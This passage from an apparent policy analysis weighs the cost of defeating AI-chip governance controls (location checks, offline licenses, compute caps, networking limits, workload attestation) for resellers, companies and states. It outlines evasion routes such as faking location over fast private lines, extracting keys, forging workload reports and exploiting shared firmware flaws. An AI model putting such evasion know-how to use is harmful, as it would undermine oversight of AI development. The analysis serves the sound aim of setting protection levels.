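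Finally, pushing a buyer onto another route can be useful even if the buyer gets the same amount of compute, because a government may be able to see and interrupt its use more easily. The claim that extra resistance "adds nothing" is correct about the amount of compute but ignores this difference. A cloud company can identify its customers and cut them off. A smuggling network leaves invoices and shipping records, and its members may face prosecution. A holder who has unlocked a chip in a private building may leave investigators much less to find.

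### How nuclear inspectors compare routes

The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar problem, because a country has several ways to get material for a nuclear weapon. It could divert material that inspectors already monitor, misuse a declared facility, build a secret one or import material covertly. Perfect seals on the monitored material would not reveal a secret enrichment plant.

The agency therefore uses acquisition path analysis. Its analysts list the technically plausible paths for a particular country, break each into steps, and judge how quickly the country could complete them given its existing facilities and skills. Inspectors then set priorities to cover the paths. For example, spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but a country has to chemically separate the plutonium before using it in a weapon. For a country with reactors and no declared separation plant, inspectors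 count the fuel and look for signs of a hidden plant.

Clemens Listner and colleagues at the Jülich research center in Germany developed a more formal version. They represent the steps as a network, use a computer to find every path through it, and use game theory to choose inspections when the country can respond by switching paths. An estimate of R − B for a single lock leaves out the possibility of switching.

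For AI chips, the method would list tampering and the routes in the table, and estimate how much computing each could deliver and how soon. In October 2026, renting abroad would have ranked near the top for a Chinese developer, so checking data centers' customers would have been a better use of money than hardening a lock. After the rule, smuggling and domestic production would rank higher, and tampering might too once locked chips made up most of the supply.

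The comparison is imperfect because the computation needed for a leading AI model keeps growing. Nuclear inspectors can measure a path against a fixed amount, such as the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb, but AI computing has no equivalent amount.

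## Which chip controls are worth the most to defeat?

Licenses and off-switches are usually the most valuable controls to defeat on any one chip, because a chip without a valid license earns almost nothing. At an assumed rent of $7 an hour, bypassing the license on a B200 is worth about $41,000 a year, while bypassing a cap that idles the same chip 10 percent of the time is worth less than $5,000. But the largest payoff from altering a single chip could come from defeating workload attestation, because one forged identity might be enough to pass off a false report about a whole training run.

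| Control | What defeating it unlocks | Chips to alter | Can one success be copied? | Who might notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Freedom from whatever follows a failed check | Each diverted chip, or none if the attacker speeds up the network | Not easily if each chip has its own key | An inspector who finds the chip missing |
| Offline license or off-switch | Nearly all of the chip's remaining output | Every chip the attacker wants to use | Yes, with a firmware flaw or a stolen signing key | The licensing authority, when renewals stop |
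| Metering and compute caps | The computation above the cap | Every capped chip, or perhaps one if the cap covers a whole run | Yes, with a firmware flaw | An auditor who compares the meter with power use |
| Networking limits | The difference between scattered chips and a training cluster | Perhaps one per group of chips | Yes, if a forged instruction can raise the limit everywhere | An inspector who checks the links between groups |
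| Workload attestation | Whatever an honest report would have cost the holder | Perhaps one | Yes, until someone revokes the key | Anyone with independent evidence of the work |

### Location verification

A failed location check doesn't stop a chip from working. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects regulators to use location data to decide where to investigate. Locking or throttling a chip remotely would require additional mechanisms. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, says location checks are valuable because they generate leads and impose costs on smugglers. It recommends following up those leads with physical inspections, and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of location checks.

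The value of faking a check therefore depends on what would happen if the smuggler failed it. Suppose one failed check in ten leads to an investigation, and the investigation costs the smuggler $100,000 per chip in seized goods and lost business. Faking the check is then worth $10,000 per chip. If nobody follows up on failed checks, faking one is worth nothing. If a failed check locks the chip, faking one is worth as much as bypassing a license, which could be as much as the $306,000 premium on a B300 in late November.

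Under the Chip Security Act, a failed check would lead to a penalty only after several further steps. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the bill, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. If the government also accepted company attestations instead of signals from the chip, a smuggler would only have to deceive the supplier.

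Where the location check does use signals from the chip, an attacker usually tries to copy the chip's private key into a device at the approved site. Each chip has its own key, so diverting 1,000 chips means extracting 1,000 keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 has a suitable key but that the key's security is unclear. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by its hardware characteristics, which would leave no key to copy. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

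An attacker may not need to alter any chips to defeat a location check. O'Gara and colleagues point out that private lines can carry a reply faster than the public internet, which makes a chip look closer than it is. The speed of light still limits how far away the chip can be, but verifiers who want a tighter estimate have to assume a slower speed. If they assume half the speed of light, a 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 750 kilometers. Over direct fiber, where signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, the chip could be 1,000 kilometers away. One fast line could serve a whole data center. Taking many measurements from many landmarks would make the location harder to fake.

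An inspector who visits the approved site may notice a missing chip, but only if the visit comes after the chip leaves. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. By faking replies, the smuggler could have hidden the move until the next inspection.

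### Offline licensing and off-switches

Some licensing designs would slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it, but this barely reduces the value of a bypass. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an expired license cuts a GPU to 1 percent of its performance, so a bypass would still recover the other 99 percent.

The attacker has to unlock every chip. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each license is for one device, so its holder can't use it on several chips. The attacker would therefore have to alter the chips one by one, find a firmware flaw they share, or steal the authority's signing key.

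The authority would notice when chips stopped requesting licenses, but broken chips stop requesting them too. An owner of 100,000 H100s would replace about 820 a year anyway. That owner might be able to pass off a few hundred unlocked chips as extra failures, but probably not 10,000. A smuggler whose chips are already out of the authority's reach has less reason to care whether it notices.

### Metering and compute caps

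A capped chip works normally until it reaches its limit, so defeating the meter gains only the computation above that limit. The example in the next table is a B200 that customers rent for 7,000 hours a year at an assumed $7 an hour, which is within the late-2026 price range. The table compares a cap that blocks 10 percent of those hours with a missing license that blocks all of them.

| Per B200 per year | Cap | License |
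|---|---|---|
| Rentable hours blocked | 700 | 7,000 |
| Rent recovered by tampering | $4,900 | $49,000 |
| Extra running costs | $200 | $8,400 |
| Unlocked value | $4,700 | $40,600 |
| Per-chip cost that makes tampering unprofitable | $230 | $32,540 |
| Break-even fleet at $2,000 per chip | None | 655 |

The capped chip's extra running costs are small because its owner already pays for hosting and most of the electricity. The last two rows use the earlier worked example's $20 million development cost, a one-in-ten chance of ruining each chip, and a $40,000 replacement price.

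Defeating the license is worth nearly nine times as much as defeating the cap, even before counting the risk of ruining the chip. That risk costs an average of $4,000 per attempt on a $40,000 chip, which wipes out almost all of the gain from removing the cap. If a locked chip will never be licensed and has no resale value, ruining it costs the owner nothing, and the break-even fleet for the license falls from 655 to 580. Either number is probably more than a large owner could pass off as broken.

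A firmware attack that ruined no chips and cost nothing to repeat would break even at 493 chips for the license and 4,256 for the cap. So a modest cap doesn't need expensive physical protection, but it still needs secure firmware if it applies to large fleets.

The owner of capped chips could also buy one extra chip for every nine they have. At $40,000 per extra chip and $8,400 a year to run it, this would cost about $9,100 per original chip over five years. Because a bypass would use some extra electricity, it is worth at most about $8,000 per chip to this owner, a third of the $24,500 in rent that the cap blocks. A buyer who can't get more chips legally would value the bypass more.

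Extra chips don't help a developer get around a cap that applies to a whole training run. Petrie and Aarne describe a system in which chips attach a running count of operations to the data they exchange, so the total stays with the model as it moves between chips. A developer might try to split the run into stages and call each one a new run. The system could slow this down by holding outside data for three months before the chips accept it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, under a cap of 10^26 operations, a run of 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

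Without the cap, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could finish that run in nine and a half months. The chips could do other work during the waiting periods, so defeating the count would mostly save the attacker time. At the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training mentioned earlier, a 30-month delay would leave a developer behind by a factor of more than 50. The attacker might also need to compromise only one processor, if that processor could pass on a half-trained model with the count erased. A control can therefore need much stronger protection when it limits a run than when it limits each chip separately.

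An auditor has a reasonable chance of catching a falsified meter, because the same computation also affects other measurements. O'Gara and colleagues suggest tracking several quantities at once, such as clock cycles, memory transfers and energy. An attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently, and the electricity meter may belong to someone else.

### Networking limits

Defeating a networking limit gains little per chip. In the earlier example with 100,000 chips, the gain was at most about $220 million for the whole fleet, or $2,200 per chip.

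But the attacker may need to alter only a few of those chips. If one bridge per group of 1,000 is enough, 100 altered chips unlock the whole $220 million, or $2.2 million each. Laboratory work costing $100,000 per chip would not be worthwhile to remove the 10 percent cap on a B200, but 100 bridges at that price would cost only $10 million. For a networking limit, even the first few chips therefore have to be extremely expensive to alter.

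The design also affects how easily a successful attack can spread to other chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe a limit that a regulator can adjust after sale, which is more flexible than a fixed group. But someone who could forge the regulator's instruction might raise the limit on every chip without opening any of them.

Encrypted links reduce what an outsider can do, but they add keys that an attacker can steal. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed scheme, each chip encrypts its traffic with one key and gives that key to every chip it sends to. This is efficient for training, where one chip often sends the same data to many others. But an attacker who compromises one recipient can read or imitate messages from every chip whose key that recipient holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip occasionally sign a record of its past messages with a private key it doesn't share, which would help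 expose the imitation.

### Workload attestation

A developer that files a false workload report gains whatever it would have lost by reporting honestly. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who says 80 percent of a data center is serving customers when all of it is training one model. If a single machine signs the report for the whole cluster, stealing its key might be enough to hide a $740 million training run. That run costs 18,500 times as much as a $40,000 chip and 37 times as much as a $20 million attack.

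A regulator could require every chip to sign for its own share of the work, so that one forged identity would cover only one chip. But the developer could then leave some chips out of the report, and the regulator would need a complete list of chips to notice. A genuine signature also covers only the work that went through the attestation system. Petrie and Aarne point out that it doesn't prevent the developer from running other software outside that system.

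Forged reports look valid, so detecting them takes evidence that doesn't depend on the stolen key, such as power use, network traffic or a whistleblower's account. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. Outside researchers helped expose the scheme by measuring emissions on the road. A regulator who can measure a data center's electricity use from outside has a similar advantage over one who reads only the signed reports.

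### Setting protection by function

In these examples, the license on a B200 is safe from a commercial attacker who counts one year's rent if defeating it costs $32,540 per chip. For the cap, $230 is enough. A networking limit might have to cost more than $2 million to defeat for each potential bridge, and extracting an attestation key might have to cost hundreds of millions of dollars once. A single target for tamper resistance would be too low for some controls or wastefully high for others.

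The type of protection matters as well as the amount. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify what chips have done, as long as nobody could tamper with many of them undetected. To guarantee what chips will do in the future, they want the self-disabling enclosure described earlier. This suggests using tamper evidence for location reports and most workload reports, and self-disabling enclosures for licenses and networking limits.

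An attacker may not need to tamper with a large number of chips to defeat attestation. If one compromised chip can attest for a whole cluster, inspectors who sample 1 percent of the chips will probably miss it. The regulator should either prevent one chip from attesting for the others or inspect that chip every time.

### Secrets that protect several things

A secret is worth stealing if anything it protects is worth more than the theft costs. Suppose a chip signs its location replies and its workload reports with the same key, and extracting the key costs $50,000. A smuggler who gains $10,000 from a false location wouldn't extract it, but a developer hiding a $740 million run would, and could then fake the chip's location at no extra cost. The key therefore needs enough protection to secure the workload reports, even when the chip is only reporting its location.

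Using two keys solves this only if stealing one doesn't reveal the other. If one attack reads both from the same memory, the second key adds effectively no protection.

When many chips depend on one secret, the value of stealing it grows with the number of chips. Petrie recommends that any secrets stored on chips be unique, so that reading one doesn't unlock many. Some of his backup designs require the licensing authority to keep copies of those secrets, creating a new target. At $40,600 a year per chip, a list of the secrets for 100,000 B200s would be worth about $4.1 billion a year to someone who could use it on all of them. His main design needs no such list, but the authority's signing key is just as valuable. Using separate signing keys for different batches would limit the value of each key, but each new key would require a change to the chip's circuit pattern, so small batches could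 be expensive.

Chips with unique keys can still share a secret. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure whose electrical properties generate a different key for each chip. The chip needs this key to decrypt its firmware, and opening the enclosure destroys the key. But the decrypted firmware could be the same on every chip, so an attacker would need only one copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, to unlock the whole fleet.

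### When one processor runs every control

Setting protection by function may not work if the functions all run on the same hardware. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes one hardened security module to check a chip's firmware and license and support its signed reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a guarantee processor for location checks, licenses, limits on training and the protection of AI models from theft. An attacker who gained full control of that processor might defeat all of these functions at once. The processor would then need enough protection for its most valuable function, and separate targets for the others would serve no purpose.

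That is true of a flaw that gives the attacker full control, but many breaks give less. Someone who extracts a chip's location key can fake its location but can't sign a license, because the authority's private key was never on the chip. Someone who falsifies a meter may be unable to forge a workload report.

Sharing a processor also has advantages, because designers can concentrate their effort on one small component and auditors have less to examine. Five weak processors could easily be worse than one strong one. As an alternative, Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, so that an attacker would have to compromise two of them. But each added processor is another part that someone could use to sabotage the chip.

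The license check is the best candidate for separate hardware. In Petrie's off-switch, the security blocks treat everything outside them as untrusted, including the processor that delivers the licenses. An attacker who controlled that processor might forge location and workload reports, but the chip would still stop when its license ran out.

Keeping the license check separate also preserves the authority's power to withhold a renewal until the holder installs a repair. If a flaw in a shared processor also let the holder skip the license check, the authority could not use renewals to make the holder repair that flaw.

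The key that signs updates needs as much protection as anything on the processor, because whoever holds it can rewrite every function there. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve each update, with more approvals for larger changes. The logic of Petrie's security blocks is part of the silicon, so a stolen update key couldn't alter them, but nobody could repair a flaw in them without replacing the chips either.

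## Why does the commercial reasoning fail when the attacker is a state?

A state may tamper with chips even if it loses money, because it may want the compute to get ahead of a rival or avoid falling behind. Rental prices don't measure that value. States also own laboratories, can order companies to cooperate, and can put $1 billion into a single operation. But even they run short of specialists and time, and some have a lot to lose if a rival catches them, so making tampering more difficult still affects what they do.

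### Four premises about the attacker

The earlier profit formula rests on four premises:

1. The attacker wants profit.
2. What it gains is worth the market price.
3. It spends only what it expects to earn back.
4. The law can punish it.

The first premise is often wrong for governments. O'Gara and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whichever nation leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and note that China set a goal that year of leading the field by 2030. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that national security drives the competition over advanced technology among the United States, China and the European Union. But a city government that unlocks chips to rent them out wants money, so the commercial formula suits it well.

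The third premise fails because a state can pay for an attack out of taxes. Suppose an attack costs $1 billion to develop and the attacker has 5,000 chips. At the worked example's margin of $84,000 per chip, the attacker recovers $420 million, for a net loss of $580 million. No investor would fund that, but a government would if it thought the cluster was worth at least $580 million more to the country than the market value of its output.

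States can also tolerate waste that would ruin a company. Companies train their largest models in a few big data centers because that is efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a state evading a ban on large training runs might instead scatter the work across many small sites. Commercial practice is therefore a poor guide to what a determined state could do.

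As for the fourth premise, a state writes the laws on its own territory and controls the police who enforce them. Other governments can prosecute its agents abroad, but they can't confiscate chips from a military data center. They have to respond by restricting trade, abandoning an agreement, or using force. The state's loss if caught, L in the formula, then depends on how much it needs from those governments.

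### Positional value

The second premise fails because compute can have positional value, meaning that its value to a state depends on how much its rivals have. Suppose two rival states each have 100,000 working chips and another 100,000 that are locked. If both unlock their chips, each has twice as much compute but neither has gained on the other. If only one does, it has a two-to-one lead. The rental price of a chip could be the same in both cases.

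Positional value also gives states a reason to keep chips away from each other. CNAS's report *Secure, Governable Chips* notes that export restrictions have cost American chip companies a lot of revenue. In return, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the restrictions keep China from competing at the cutting edge of AI. The same paper points out that rivals could see advanced AI as a threat to their security, their sovereignty and the survival of their governments. A government that believes this will value a locked cluster by how it affects those threats rather than by the market price of a GPU-hour.

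The positional value of a cluster can be far above its rent or close to zero, depending on how much the cluster raises a state's chance of leading in AI. For a hypothetical government that values leading the world in AI at $1 trillion, raising its chance of leading by one percentage point is worth $10 billion. Ten thousand unlocked B200s would yield about $406 million a year at the $7 rent used earlier. But 10,000 B200s might not change the odds at all, since OpenAI alone was using more than 70 times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

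*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a model of how a state might make this choice. Two powers have agreed to restrict AI development, and each is deciding whether to cheat. The model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1. If one side cheats, an unrestricted race eventually follows. Let w be the value of winning the race, r the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and h the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

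w(1 − r)h < 1.

The paper suggests w = 1.5 and r = 0.1 as reasonable values, which make cheating worthwhile only if the cheater has a better than 74 percent chance of winning. A rival that notices quickly can respond in kind, which keeps the chance near 50 percent. But if a state finds a firmware flaw that unlocks all its chips while its rival's stay locked, and this raises its chance of winning to 90 percent, cheating is worth about 1.2 and the agreement is no longer stable.

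The result is very sensitive to how badly the state wants to win. If w is 2 instead of 1.5, a 56 percent chance of winning is enough. A high risk of catastrophe works in the other direction. If r is above 1 − 1/w, which is one-third when w is 1.5, cheating never pays, however good the odds. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/w, which doesn't follow from its own condition.)

The condition doesn't include the rent or the cost of the attack. The cost matters only because it limits how many chips a state can unlock before its rival responds. As the paper acknowledges, the model is probably too optimistic about stability because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe such as nuclear war. A state that would much rather lose than suffer a catastrophe has less to fear from a race.

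### How much states put into attacks

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting AI models from theft. It sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", from amateur attempts to the top projects of the most capable states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same categories to the theft of research techniques.

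| Category | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Who typically mounts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
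| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

These budgets leave out much of what a state already has, including infrastructure built up over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications. The earlier estimate for a laboratory attack on an AI chip was $11 million, including $2 million for equipment but not counting failed attempts. A state that already owned the equipment would need $9 million, which fits within the OC4 budget. The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations of that size a year. On these numbers, breaking a chip in a laboratory wouldn't have to be a top national priority.

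The comparison is rough because the categories describe stealing information from an organization, not breaking a chip that the attacker already holds. A state that has the chip doesn't need to break into a network, but it does need people who understand the circuits of advanced chips, and most hackers don't. The categories fit the theft of a signing key much better. Splitting chips into batches of 10,000, each with its own key, could make a $1 billion theft unprofitable for a criminal, but it might not stop a state that badly needed those 10,000 chips.

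A $1 billion operation is a big commitment for some states and a modest one for others. RAND reports that the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. Spread over four years, the operation would cost $250 million a year, which is about 7 percent of the US figure and 31 to 63 percent of the North Korean one.

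### Public spending on chip factories

States have spent far more than $1 billion to secure a supply of chips. China's state-run funds have put more than $40 billion into older types of chip since 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy paper *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips*. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research. *After the CHIPS Act* (Kannan and Feldgoise, 2022) describes the law as a deliberate move into industrial policy.

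This spending is evidence that governments will pay well above the market price for a secure supply, since both countries could have bought many of these chips more cheaply abroad. It is weaker evidence that they would pay as much to tamper with chips, because factories bring benefits that tampering doesn't. They create jobs and can supply older chips for cars, medical devices and fighter jets. A factory can also keep producing for decades, while a tampering method works only on chips the state can obtain, and perhaps only until someone fixes the flaw.

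Spending on a domestic chip industry could even reduce a state's interest in tampering. The Chinese government has discouraged Chinese companies from buying H200s that the US was willing to license, apparently because it prefers to build up its own industry. A government with that preference may not want to spend $1 billion unlocking foreign chips.

### What a state can do that a company can't

A state can run its own failure-analysis laboratory, so it doesn't have to rent the tools, as other attackers do, or explain to an outside owner why thousands of AI chips are arriving. Its staff can also practice on each new generation of chips without needing any one attack to pay off. Petrie and Aarne describe hardware security as favoring the attacker more than cryptography does, so this practice could be very valuable.

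States can also compromise a supplier, which Ansari considers the greater threat because one backdoor can affect a whole production run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recounts suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

Changing only some of the chips is riskier for the attacker. The same paper proposes testing one in every 1,000 finished devices and examining some of those in great physical detail. But even if the tests always detected an altered device, they would catch a batch of 1,000 altered devices only 63 percent of the time, and a batch of 100 about 10 percent of the time.

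Some states have much more of this power than others. The United States could approach a leading chip supplier at home or in a friendly country, while China would have to infiltrate one abroad. A state can also target a supplier's employees. RAND's list of ways to steal an AI model includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, all of which could also work against a company that holds signing keys.

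A state can compel chip owners within its borders to help. A cloud company with 50 locked chips has no reason to develop an attack, but a government can order 100 such companies to hand over their chips and keep quiet about it, giving it 5,000 chips. Governments differ in how easily they can do this. Bradford and colleagues argue that constitutional powers and legal institutions shape each government's technology strategy, and a company is harder to compel if it can challenge the order in court.

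Finally, a state may be content to keep an exploit secret until a crisis. A company has to use an exploit to profit from it, and each use risks exposing it. With the remote firmware attack described earlier, the state could then unlock 100,000 chips in a little over eight hours. Inspectors who had visited the week before would have found nothing wrong, because nobody had altered any chips yet.

Waiting to use the exploit is also risky. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that a repair or a new generation of chips makes the exploit useless, it has about a 51 percent chance of still working after three years. The state can't be sure the exploit still works without testing it, but it can do that privately on a few chips.

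### Why cost still matters to a state

Even a state that doesn't care about profit has a limited budget. The number of chips it can unlock is the budget minus the one-time cost, divided by the per-chip cost. The table assumes that the one-time cost is $20 million and that tampering ruins no chips. It includes a $10 billion budget because a state might treat large-scale tampering as an industrial project instead of an intelligence operation.

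| Per-chip cost | Chips unlocked for $1 billion | Chips unlocked for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 490,000 | 4,990,000 |
| $20,000 | 49,000 | 499,000 |
| $100,000 | 9,800 | 99,800 |
| $1 million | 980 | 9,980 |

A one-time cost of $20 million barely affects these totals. Raising it to $500 million would cut the figures in the first column roughly in half, while raising the per-chip cost from $2,000 to $100,000 would cut them by 98 percent. So for states too, the per-chip cost matters most, unless they need to alter only a few chips.

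A state may run out of skilled labor before it runs out of money. If a laboratory attack takes eight hours per chip and the state wants 100,000 chips within a year, it needs about 92 machines running day and night, which would cost $184 million at $2 million each. It also needs about 400 trained operators, or 40 percent of the staff of an OC5 operation. That would be hard but not impossible. If every chip had Petrie's embedded off-switch and needed 10,000 bypasses of six minutes each, the state would need more than 11,000 machines and 50,000 operators, far more than even an OC5 operation could supply.

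A state may also have less time than a company. If it needs a cluster before a conflict it expects in two years, an attack that takes three years is useless, however little it costs.

A state's decision also depends on whether it has cheaper ways to get computing power. At $100,000 per chip, $1 billion would unlock 9,800 B300s that the state already held, or about 22,500 H100s' worth of computing. At 2025 prices, the same money would buy about 38,000 H100s' worth of Huawei chips. A state that could get those extra Huawei chips would do better to buy them. If Huawei's factories were already at their limit, the state might pay for the attack instead.

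Other secret projects also need the most prized specialists. RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely mount operations in its top category, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer to a "handful" of them. A chip attack would have to compete with spying on foreign governments and preparing for war to be one of those few operations.

### What a state risks if someone finds out

A state that depends on imported chips can lose its supply if it is caught tampering. A country that imports 50,000 locked chips a year and secretly unlocks 5,000 risks losing 50,000 chips every year for a one-time gain of 5,000. The US rule on remote access already threatens penalties of this kind, though they have much less force against China, which can't legally buy the most advanced American chips anyway.

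A state that has signed an agreement on AI can lose its rivals' restraint if it is caught tampering. In the model described above, detection ends the agreement and starts the race. How much this deters a state depends on how far ahead it can get before anyone notices.

The response could also be military. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites this as a case where intelligence agencies found a site that inspectors didn't know about. According to the paper, agencies would search for secret AI projects in similar ways, such as watching for unexplained buildings in satellite images and for AI researchers who suddenly change their behavior.

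Retaliation deters a state only if its rivals will still be able to retaliate. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) warn that AI might become so powerful that one violation would leave nobody able to punish the violator. They want chips that prevent violations even by states, though they are uncertain how secure such chips can be made. If they are right about the danger, the threat of punishment is weakest when a state has the most to gain from cheating.

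### States that must hide and states that don't care

CNAS says that the defenses a chip needs depend on whether its setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. A state that has signed a treaty or imports chips under license has to tamper covertly, because it would lose the benefits of the treaty or license if it were caught. A state that already faces an embargo and holds smuggled chips can tamper openly, because it has no inspectors to deceive and few such benefits to lose.

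A covert attacker has to limit how many chips it alters and how many people know. It may have to explain missing chips to inspectors and, if the chips keep a log, perhaps why some were switched off for a week. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. But good tamper evidence would push a covert state toward methods that leave no marks on the chip, such as firmware flaws, stolen keys and compromised suppliers.

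Detecting those methods requires evidence from outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification, only one of which relies on security features inside the chip. Two others use external devices, and the remaining three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. According to the paper, states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers and interviews are much more likely to reveal a physical attack that needs 400 operators than a firmware attack by a team of ten.

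Tamper evidence and threats to cut off supply are useless against a state that tampers openly. The remaining defenses are to make unlocking slow and to use enclosures that disable the chip when someone tampers with it. Each ruined chip costs such a state more than it costs an ordinary buyer, because the state has to buy the replacement at smugglers' prices. At $375,000 for a B300, losing one chip in ten adds an average of $37,500 to the cost of each attempt.

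A state can also switch from one kind of attacker to the other. It could honor an agreement for years while its laboratory worked on breaking the chips' locks, then withdraw and unlock all its chips at once. An agreement that relies only on verification is especially vulnerable to a sudden exit, because the chips have no locks and their owners can redirect them immediately. Locks would give rivals time to respond if every thousand chips took months of work to unlock, but almost none if the chips shared a firmware flaw.

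## How much tamper resistance is enough?

A control has enough tamper resistance when breaking it costs more than the attacker gains, so the resistance needed depends on the attacker. In three worked examples, a cost of about $110,000 per chip would deter a reseller with 64 chips, a company with 10,000 and a state that wants 100,000. The one-time cost needed to deter them ranges from $6.3 million for the reseller to $9.8 billion for the state. Inspections, frequent license renewals and the threat of losing future supply can reduce the resistance the chip itself needs, but they do little against a state that tampers openly.

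### The competing standards

Ansari sets a different standard for each kind of attacker. For commercial and non-state attackers, breaking a control should cost more than complying with it. An attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors could find by visiting, cutting open a sample chip or comparing registry entries. For the first group, how expensive an attack has to be depends on what compliance means. An attack that costs $1,000 per chip is expensive enough if compliance means paying a $500 license fee, but if it means leaving the chip switched off, the attack has to cost more than everything the chip could earn.

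FlexHEG's designers started from a higher standard. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for devices that can withstand tampering even by states, because rival governments would rely on them instead of a referee they both trust. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the idea, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can assure everyone that no credible effort could get around them. Otherwise, decisions would still be driven by the fear that someone else will release a more powerful system first. The designers concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

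Petrie and Aarne set a lower bar in a companion report, where they write that circumvention only has to cost more than it is worth "for most actors in most circumstances". They would supplement the hardware with intelligence gathering, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Their precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say raised the cost of cheating through impromptu inspections. This is a discouraging example, because the convention has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it.

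Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, has argued for keeping expectations of on-chip controls modest and preferring simpler measures. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) review ten checks that could be in place within about a year, including site visits, customer screening and location checks. They argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can still evade it.

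The strictest proposals don't rely on the chip at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says that until verification technology matures, inspectors would probably have to monitor chips on site continuously, or owners would have to switch them off. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) instead calls for chip providers to use anti-tamper technology throughout design, manufacturing and integration, but it doesn't specify how much an attack should cost.

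Much of the disagreement arises because people picture different attackers. Few people would expect a location check that costs a few dollars per chip to stop an army, or demand an enclosure that could withstand one if they were worried only about resellers. The hardest case is a state that breaks the rules openly. Petrie calls this the "ambitious" threat model for his off-switch, which he designs mainly to resist a covert $1 billion project.

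### Three attackers

Each example assumes that 90 percent of chips survive the attack and, to begin with, that nobody catches the attacker. Let U be what a working chip brings in and W what the same chip is worth while locked. If someone has already developed the attack, the most its user would pay to alter one chip is

0.9U − W.

This is the earlier profit formula for a single chip, with the loss from ruined chips included.

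The reseller has smuggled 64 locked B300s into China, enough to fill eight servers. Buyers there pay $187,500 for a working chip, which is half the late-November asking price. The reseller could still sell a locked chip abroad for the US price of $69,000.

The company owns 10,000 B200s with three years of useful life left, but their licenses have expired and the authority won't renew them. At the $7 rent used earlier, each would earn $40,600 a year after running costs, or $121,800 over three years. The company can't sell the locked chips or buy replacements. It prepared its attack while the licenses were still valid, so it hasn't lost any rent.

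The state wants 100,000 working B200s for one training run lasting about 100 days. Renting that many for the run would cost $1.7 billion. The state values the run at $10 billion after running costs, or $100,000 per working chip. The $10 billion is the same invented figure used earlier for a one-percentage-point better chance of leading the world in AI. The state already holds the 111,000 locked chips it would need to end up with 100,000 working ones, and has no other use for them.

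| | Reseller | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip cost that deters, if the attack already exists | $100,000 | $110,000 | $90,000 |
| One-time cost that deters, if each chip then costs $2,000 to alter | $6.3 million | $1.1 billion | $9.8 billion |

The per-chip figures are close together partly by coincidence. If the state valued its run only at the market rent, a cost of about $13,000 per chip would deter it. The one-time costs vary because they depend on the number of chips.

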